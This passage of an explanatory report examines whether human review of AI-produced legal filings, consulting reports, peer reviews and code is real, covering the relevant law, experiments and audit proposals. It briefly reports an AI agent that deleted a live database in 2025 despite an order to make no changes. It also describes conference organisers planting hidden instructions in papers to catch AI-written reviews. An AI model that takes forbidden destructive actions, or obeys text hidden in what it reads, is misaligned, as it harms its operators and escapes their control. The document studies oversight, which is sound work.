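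Sullivan & Cromwell already required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI, and the training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every citation independently. The firm said that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that its separate citation review had also missed the errors.

News coverage made the second check sound more definite than the firm's letter did. PYMNTS, relaying a Reuters report, and Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, both refer to a "secondary" review process. The firm didn't use that word, and it didn't disclose who carried out the review, how long it took, whether the reviewers used AI, or which AI tool its lawyers had used. A second lawyer may have read the motion and missed the errors, or done only part of the usual check. The case is therefore evidence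 that a review process failed, but not that same-model review caused the failure.

The letter's list of corrections has 42 entries, 21 for the motion and 21 for other documents in the case. The firm said the errors in those other documents were clerical or minor and that it did not believe AI had caused them. If so, its lawyers were also missing small citation errors that AI had not introduced. The firm found them only when it reread everything after the errors in the motion came to light.

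That classification could be wrong in places. One of the corrections in the other documents fixes the subtitles of two reports on forced labour. Plausible but wrong subtitles are a familiar AI error, although a tired person can also make them. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) argues that lawyers may edit more lightly when given a finished AI draft, and recommends that people check every line on paper. The explanation fits the experiments on automation bias, but the firm's letter contains no evidence for or against it.

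A Delaware case shows the shortage of time more clearly. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Lawyers from elsewhere often need a local colleague to join them in a case. The local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute, but accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge fined only the other two.

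Naito cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zone", which means a person who takes the blame for a system they have little control over. The term only partly fits the local lawyer, because he couldn't control when the draft arrived but could have refused to put his name on it. Holding him responsible gives the next local lawyer a reason to refuse, provided they wouldn't lose the client by refusing.

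Consulting firms have made the same kind of error. Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a non-existent book to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its team had used GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

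Both the government department and Deloitte could have caught the false references before publication. The disclosure covered the use of AI in producing the report, but not who had reviewed the draft or whether the reviewers had used AI. The department said the corrections didn't change the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, but readers who find invented evidence for some of a report's claims have good reason to check the others.

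In these cases, a reviewer could have read every word and followed the argument without looking up the citations, particularly if they assumed that the author had done so. The errors therefore don't prove that nobody read the document. Careful reading gives almost no protection against this type of error, because the reviewer has to open the source to catch it.

### AI in scholarly peer review

Researchers, usually unpaid, review each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. The author may now use a model to write the paper, and the reviewer may use one to assess it. Machine-learning conferences offer the best data because some publish their reviews.

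Peer reviewers' use of AI has grown quickly. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several conferences held after ChatGPT's release. By the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), about 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated, according to an estimate cited by Naito. The two figures measure different things, and software that detects AI writing makes mistakes and can't determine whether the reviewer read the paper. One reviewer may study a paper for hours and have a chatbot turn their notes into polished English, while another pastes in the paper and submits the output.

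Organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added instructions to the papers that ordinary readers could not see, telling any AI model to include two unusual phrases in its review. Some reviewers who had agreed not to use AI submitted reviews containing the phrases, and the organisers rejected 497 papers associated with reviewers who had broken the rule.

The hidden phrases work rather like seeded errors. They show that a reviewer gave the paper to a model and left the model's odd wording in the review, though the reviewer may still have read the paper. The method misses anyone who noticed the phrases, gave the model their own summary instead of the paper, or used a model that ignored the instructions, so the number of people caught is a minimum.

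AI-assisted peer reviews seem to be slightly more generous than unassisted ones. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. Among papers close to the acceptance threshold, those that received an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't.

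Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for the paper's quality, but not for differences between reviewers. Those who use AI may be busier, less expert or naturally more lenient. The comparison of acceptance rates is weaker still because it matches different papers with each other. A difference of a few percentage points is plausible and would matter to the affected authors, but neither result proves that AI made the reviews more generous.

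*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews to test whether AI reviewers are especially generous to AI-written papers, as they might be if models favour familiar writing. AI-assisted reviews showed no such favouritism once the researchers took paper quality into account. Before that adjustment, they appeared to favour AI-assisted papers because they were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones.

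The same study found that fully AI-generated reviews gave such similar scores that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. People who used AI as an aid were less prone to this. For an organiser, reviews that barely distinguish between papers are therefore a bigger concern than models favouring papers written with AI help. The study's results also contrast with the controlled tests of self-preference described earlier, perhaps because a paper written with AI help still contains a person's ideas and results.

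AI can also comment on a human review instead of replacing it. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 that covered more than 20,000 reviews. For a randomly selected group of these, an AI system privately suggested changes to comments that were vague, unprofessional or apparently based on a misunderstanding of the paper.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews, adding an average of 80 words. Assessors who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews more informative. Discussions between authors and reviewers also became longer. The feedback had no clear effect on which papers the conference accepted.

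Working in this order helps because the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the model's output. Random assignment also makes the result much stronger than comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't. But the trial measured how clear and useful the reviews were, not how many errors the reviewers found in the papers. A reviewer who missed a faulty proof can write a clearer review and still recommend acceptance.

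About one in twenty papers accepted by two major computer science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented, according to a second estimate cited by Naito. Several people had reviewed each paper. If none of them looked up the references, adding another reviewer who didn't look them up either would not have helped.

Peer reviewers generally take an author's data on trust. This was a weakness before chatbots, and AI has made it easier to produce material that exploits it. Naito recalls that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major trial of hydroxychloroquine because of a published paper whose data nobody could verify. The journal later retracted the paper.

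### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

These cases show that nominal review happens in several professions, including at well-resourced organisations with sensible policies, but they can't show how often. Mukunda notes that a database of AI citation incidents in court grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, but the number of filings written with AI and the number of people looking for mistakes also grew.

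Nobody knows how many filings were written with AI, so the 1,333 incidents don't give an error rate. If there were a million such filings, about one in 750 had a known problem, and if there were ten million, about one in 7,500 did. Either rate would leave out errors that no one noticed. Many entries also come from people representing themselves and from small firms, who may have had no second reviewer.

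Published cases contain many invented sources and few errors of judgement because invented sources are easier to prove. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a citation and can show within minutes that it is false. A model's subtle misinterpretation of a real case is much harder to expose, because the other side can defend the interpretation. Errors of judgement like this may be just as common as invented sources, and more harmful. The mix also depends on who has a motive to complain. Wrongly denied insurance claims are more likely to appear than wrongly paid ones, because patients have a reason to contest a denial.

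Courts don't usually need to reconstruct how a filing was reviewed. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, so a false citation can be enough for a sanction whether or not the lawyer checked it. This is a good rule for deciding who is responsible, but it means that judgments often leave out details that would help others prevent similar failures, such as how much time the reviewer had and what the reviewer relied on.

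### When human involvement counts in law

Under European data protection law, it matters what the human did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but in some of these cases the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision.

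Under guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Human oversight must be meaningful, not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count as human oversight.

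The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company argued that a specialist team in Kraków had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the employees had or that they had done much more than a "purely symbolic act", and the drivers had not had a chance to discuss the accusations in person.

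The burden of proof made a large difference. Uber said that at least two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver for fraud, but two people who look at the same automated report without questioning it provide little more protection than one. The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed, and a record of their agreement didn't show that.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated their credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

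The test is how much the outcome depends on the machine, regardless of who formally signs. This makes evasion harder, but a high rate of agreement can't show whether the bank's employees would have noticed a wrong score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

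The high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, regulators can't enforce Article 14, but it shows what they will expect.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since people in the earlier experiments followed wrong advice even when they knew the machine could err. Naito cites an argument that Article 14 can't solve automation bias for generative models. That seems too pessimistic if providers use the article's other requirements to give reviewers something they can verify, but an on-screen warning is unlikely to help much.

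### Would a reviewer who relies on the same model pass?

None of these European rules expressly forbids a reviewer from using the model that produced the work, so compliance depends on how the reviewer uses it. For example, a bank employee may have to decide whether to refuse a loan after a model has recommended refusal.

If the employee reads only the model's summary and signs, the review probably wouldn't meet the GDPR guidance, because the employee would have considered only the data the model selected, not all the relevant data. Asking the model to check its recommendation again wouldn't help much. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the bank would still be drawing strongly on the model's output, however many times the model had confirmed it.

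There is a much better case that the review is meaningful if the employee reads the application, asks the model where a particular income figure came from, and opens the bank statement to confirm it. The model helps find the evidence, but the employee can draw a different conclusion from that evidence. The employee would also need the authority to approve the loan and enough time to use that authority.

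Between these two is an employee who has the full file open but uses the model's summary to choose which pages to read. This person formally has the authority, the competence and the data. The legal tests don't measure whether the reviewer's errors correlate with the model's, so they could easily accept a review that misses whatever the model missed. Article 14 comes closest to addressing this. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, it requires in most cases that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The reviewers are independent of each other, but they all start from the match the system proposed.

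These laws also don't cover much of the work discussed so far. Article 22 protects people from certain decisions about them, so it generally wouldn't apply to a pull request, a consulting report or a legal brief. US insurers are subject to different rules. In California, for instance, only a licensed physician who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues can deny coverage based on medical necessity. Cigna's doctors may well be licensed, but the dispute is over whether they evaluated the claims, and a log of electronic signatures can't show whether they did.

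## Trials of ways to keep review real, and how to measure it

An organisation can test its reviewers on work whose errors it already knows, which gives it better evidence than the records a court has to rely on when judging a past review. It can use the same tests to check whether a remedy helps reviewers catch more of the errors that the machine missed, without rejecting much more sound work or spending more time than the extra catches are worth. Few trials have measured all three outcomes: errors caught, sound work rejected and time spent.

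### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The most directly tested remedies are cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it.

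Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

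When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did far worse than those with no AI. Accuracy across all meals barely changed, so forcing probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the table puts that loss at five percentage points, which could be due to chance. If the loss is real, then in 10,000 decisions with a model that errs 1% of the time, forcing would prevent 19 errors and cause about 495. That trade makes sense only where a missed error does much more damage than a needless change.

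The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two. The radiologists described earlier who graded mammograms before seeing the AI's grade still changed correct grades to wrong ones about a third of the time.

The evidence here gives only mild support to the common claim that forcing is unpopular. Participants rated the forced versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but differences in trust and in how much they wanted to use the system could be due to chance. People who liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its review tool by user satisfaction could easily choose badly. People who tried the literature-review pipeline tested by Islam and colleagues even asked for stronger manual checkpoints.

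Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, also found that the popularity of a review exercise was a poor guide to how well it worked. In their trial, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts across five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Those who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered "what if" questions, yet people perceived the "what if" questions as more helpful.

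Asking either kind of question did not produce clearly different results from asking none. One adjusted analysis in the paper gives lower odds of accurate feedback with the assumption questions than with no questions, which contradicts the raw results. The trial therefore gives stronger support for choosing one kind of question over the other than for asking questions at all.

Both trials recruited participants online, and such participants may have little reason to check the AI's work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, while all four of the others gave experts realistic tasks. Experts can show automation bias too, as in the mammogram experiments, but forcing may help them less because they already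 check more.

A simpler change is to make rejection as easy as approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Many review tools let people approve with one click but expect a written explanation for a rejection. Asking for one sentence either way, such as what the reviewer tested, would remove that difference. It would add a minute or so to each approval, and reviewers could start pasting the same sentence every time.

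### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

Reviewers might check more carefully if they expected to answer for mistakes. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes flight simulations by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which holding people accountable for accurate decisions or overall performance reduced automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, except those whom the researchers held accountable.

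Results for professionals are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated routes in airline-style cockpits that failed in small ways. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same link among students and commercial pilots. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the link doesn't show that an employer can get people to check more by making them feel accountable.

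Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment in which people chose job applicants using a dashboard that made recommendations. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision didn't make them check more. Code owners already have their names on every approval, so reminding them again that they are responsible would probably achieve little.

What reviewers are held accountable for may matter more than how often someone reminds them to review carefully. An engineer whose manager tracks time to merge is accountable for speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets and giving oversight to people who don't benefit when the work is approved. This slows output. It may also lead to more needless rejections, since reviewers who expect blame for every error they miss have good reason to reject anything doubtful. A trial of accountability should count those rejections as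 well as the errors caught.

### Practice with the machine's mistakes

In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, warning participants that the system could make mistakes worked better than appealing to their responsibility. Participants who got the warning checked the system's recommendations more, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues also describe process-control studies in which people who had seen the aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards.

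General doubt about an aid is not enough, however, to make people look for what it misses. In the experiment that *Automation* describes, Skitka told students that their monitoring aid might miss things. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave notice of about 81% of events when it gave notice of 94%. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18.

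Training should therefore have people find particular errors. A code owner could practise on the billing task described earlier, where the tests passed but the refunds were wrong. Such practice takes hours away from real reviews, and the team would have to update the examples as the model's mistakes changed. The training would have worked if reviewers then caught more errors of kinds it had not covered. If they only caught more refund bugs, they might just have learned to look for those.

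### Planting errors in real work

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. An organisation could seed errors into a review queue in the same way to measure how well its reviewers perform. This might also improve their performance by making errors less rare. The laboratory search experiments described earlier are encouraging. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only change that helped volunteers find rare targets, though they also caused more false alarms.

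Suppose 2 of every 100 changes contain a serious error. Adding nine changes with seeded errors would raise the share of faulty ones to about 10%. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the miss rate fell from 31% to 19% with an increase of that size. Nobody knows whether code reviewers would respond the same way, but if they did, the team would catch over a third of the errors that now escape by reviewing 9% more changes.

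Someone also has to write convincing test errors and make sure none reaches customers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a test error a break, a change of task or retraining. If managers used the results in performance evaluations instead, reviewers would have a strong incentive to learn to recognize the test errors. Ghanem advises keeping these errors confidential and changing them regularly.

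A rising catch rate on seeded errors is an improvement only if reviewers also catch more real errors. To check this, a team could have experts closely examine a random sample of approved changes before seeding begins and another several months later.

### Practices that many teams use

Software teams have adopted several other remedies without waiting for trials. Newman and colleagues asked developers which ones they had used or seen, and which two they found most helpful.

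| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the change's purpose and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Blocks on very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| Tools or processes for deciding what to review first | 17% | 8% |

These are opinions about helpfulness, and developers may favour whatever makes reviewing less tiring. For example, self-review by authors saves colleagues a lot of irritation but leaves them the harder errors. Developers also named useful ways to deal with AI comments that were inaccurate, wordy or ignored, but none for relying on the AI too much. Yet that problem was not rare, as 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they had relied on AI.

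In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of reviewers said that before reviewing an AI-written change, they ask for its purpose, how it was made or a clear human owner. Some refuse to review broad AI-generated changes in one pass. These demands take reviewers little effort, and reviewers learn what the code should do, though a model may have written the explanation.

The table below gives a fair test for six practices that are in use but have little evidence behind them.

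| Practice | Main cost | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of a change | Authors spend time splitting work | Reviewers catch more seeded errors per hour, including errors that span two changes |
| Cap on each reviewer's load | Changes wait longer, or the team requests fewer | Reviewers catch as many errors late in the day as early in the day |
| Sorting by risk | Changes rated low-risk get little attention | Close reading of a random sample finds far fewer serious errors in low-risk changes |
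| Reviewer model from another developer | Extra fees and more findings to check | It finds real errors that a second run of the first model misses |
| Limit on rounds of AI review | Some errors that another round would find remain | Further rounds rarely find anything serious |
| Separate tools for author and reviewer | Two set-ups to maintain | Reviewers catch more of the author's model's own errors than they do with the author's tool |

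Tools that use different models can still make the same mistakes if they share instructions. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees wants developers to write code with the same AI instructions that the team uses to review it. This makes the code more consistent, but any mistake in the instructions then affects both writing and review. Suppose the insurer's instructions listed its older system's limit as 500 requests a second instead of 50. The developer's tool would write code that overloaded the system, and the reviewer's tool would approve it, even if different companies had built the two models. Ghanem recommends measuring how much the two tools' errors overlap, and measuring again whenever either model changes.

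### Comprehension audits

When authors can't explain their own changes, a reviewer can't tell whether anyone understands the code. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test that understanding directly. The audits are meant for companies that build the most advanced AI models, where a mistake in the code can pass into a trained model.

An auditor from outside the team chooses a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training process, and studies the code and records. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting that lasts perhaps 90 minutes. They have to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

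At least one person has to give an adequate answer about each important part of the design, the code and the process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field knows. The auditor can pass the team, pass it on condition that it fixes a minor gap, or fail it. If the team fails, the company must halt the release of every system that depends on the contribution until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

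An auditor can't examine everything, so the number of audits matters. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, one chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Therefore

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when failure rates are low, auditors should look for warning signs rather than rely on chance alone.

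The formula assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If they recognise only 70%, the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 24 and from 90 to 130. Even after 17 audits with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. If four people attend each 90-minute meeting, 17 audits take 102 hours of staff time and 90 take 540, before counting the auditors' preparation.

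One objection is that staff could cram for the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the short notice makes this difficult and that auditors should look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. Cramming would still have some benefit, because somebody would understand the system afterwards.

Auditors might also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. The proposed answer is to require external audits by law and not let the company choose the auditor. Engineers could also become scapegoats for systems they can't control, so Bodkin and colleagues would make responsibility collective and forbid disciplinary action. That helps, but an engineer whose answers halted a major release may still suffer for it in ways that no rule covers.

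The most fundamental objection to comprehension audits is that AI could check AI, so people wouldn't need to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own. That is fair, but nobody has shown that comprehension audits work either, because no company has tried one. A team that could explain the insurer's claim-status panel perfectly might still have missed the policyholder's name in the log.

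Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, and cite earlier work by Mosier and colleagues on accountability. The experiment with airline pilots gives some reason to doubt this. Bodkin and colleagues want a first trial in which failures would not halt anything. The trial would be most useful if it showed whether teams that pass the audit catch more seeded errors in their own systems than teams that fail.

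### Measuring a reviewer with and without the tool

Suppose a team plants 40 errors in its changes and a reviewer working without AI finds 28. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%, so the reviewer could be missing almost half of such errors or less than a fifth. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 320 errors, so most teams would have to combine results from several reviewers.

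Planting even 40 errors takes a while if they are to stay rare. At one error in every 50 changes, a reviewer who handles 120 changes a week would need about four months to see them all. Planting them more often would inflate the catch rate, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

Next, comparable reviewers check the same changes with the AI tool. The team runs the tool beforehand to see which errors it misses. In this invented example, it misses 15 of the 40.

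| Errors | Found without the tool | Found with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 25 that the tool flags | 19 (76%) | 24 (96%) |
| 15 that the tool misses | 9 (60%) | 6 (40%) |
| All 40 | 28 (70%) | 30 (75%) |

The tool raises the overall catch rate by five points, but reviewers find a third fewer of the errors that the tool misses. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would not see that drop. Skitka's monitoring aid had a similar effect on students.

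The team could get more from the same tool if the author fixed everything it flagged before the review and reviewers worked without seeing its findings. The tool and the reviewers together would then catch 25 + 9, or 34 of the 40, but the team would also have to test whether reviewers did as well on what was left.

With only 15 errors in the middle row, the difference between 60% and 40% could easily be due to chance. If ten reviewers in each group produced the same percentages, the gap would still be 20 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 31, or somewhat wider because everyone saw the same 15 errors. Like the missing experiment described earlier, the test should also include many sound changes and some errors that the author's model made itself.

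### Override rates need an error rate beside them

Most organisations already have override rates in their logs, so they are tempted to use them instead. But a reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they override, which gives an upper limit:

catch rate ≤ override rate / machine's true error rate

An override rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose a reviewer overrides 50 of 1,000 outputs. If 100 outputs were wrong, the reviewer caught at most half of them. If 20 were wrong, the reviewer rejected at least 30 correct outputs. Even if exactly 50 were wrong, so that the override rate equals the error rate, the reviewer may have rejected 50 correct outputs and approved every wrong one. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

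Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. This is right once the person has checked enough outputs. If the machine errs 1% of the time, the first 20 outputs have an 82% chance of containing no errors. For 500 outputs, that chance is below 1%, so a reviewer who has approved them all has almost certainly approved a mistake.

To estimate the true error rate, experts have to re-examine a random sample of outputs without knowing what the reviewer decided. They will also miss some errors, so their estimate will usually be too low.

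### Dropping approvals that add nothing

All these remedies try to improve human approval. A rival approach is to remove it wherever it adds nothing and use reviewers' time for riskier work. Ghanem makes a strong case for this, arguing that mass approval encourages complacency. He hypothesizes that checking a sample of actions within firm limits would catch more errors than having a person approve every action, and he suggests how to test this.

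AI systems can already do some of this work without human approval. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems had to find and repair security flaws with no human help. According to Ghanem, they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those. He would let systems test software in isolation without approval, because mistakes there do little harm and are easy to undo, but he would still require a person to approve changes to the code that checks passwords.

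Technical limits can also protect a system when nobody is paying attention. Ghanem describes an AI agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an order to make no changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data and making recovery easier, rather than asking people to watch the agent more closely.

In the theory section's example of 120 changes a week, about 2 of the 6 errors escaped when the reviewer sorted the changes by risk. Reading the 90 low-risk changes took about 33 hours per error caught, compared with about 4 hours for the 30 risky ones. If the reviewer skipped the low-risk changes and spent 40 minutes on each risky one, about 1.7 errors would escape.

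That result depends on how accurate the risk ratings are, such as those that decide which changes to Claude Code need a person's approval. If the ratings were no better than chance, about 4.7 errors would escape, compared with 3.6 if the reviewer spent equal time on everything. People would also stop seeing most of the changes to their system, which would make the risky ones harder to judge.

A team can check its risk ratings by having someone spend about two and a half hours a week closely reading five randomly chosen low-risk changes. Over 20 weeks, those 100 changes should contain about one serious error if the ratings are as good as the example assumes, and about five if they are worthless.
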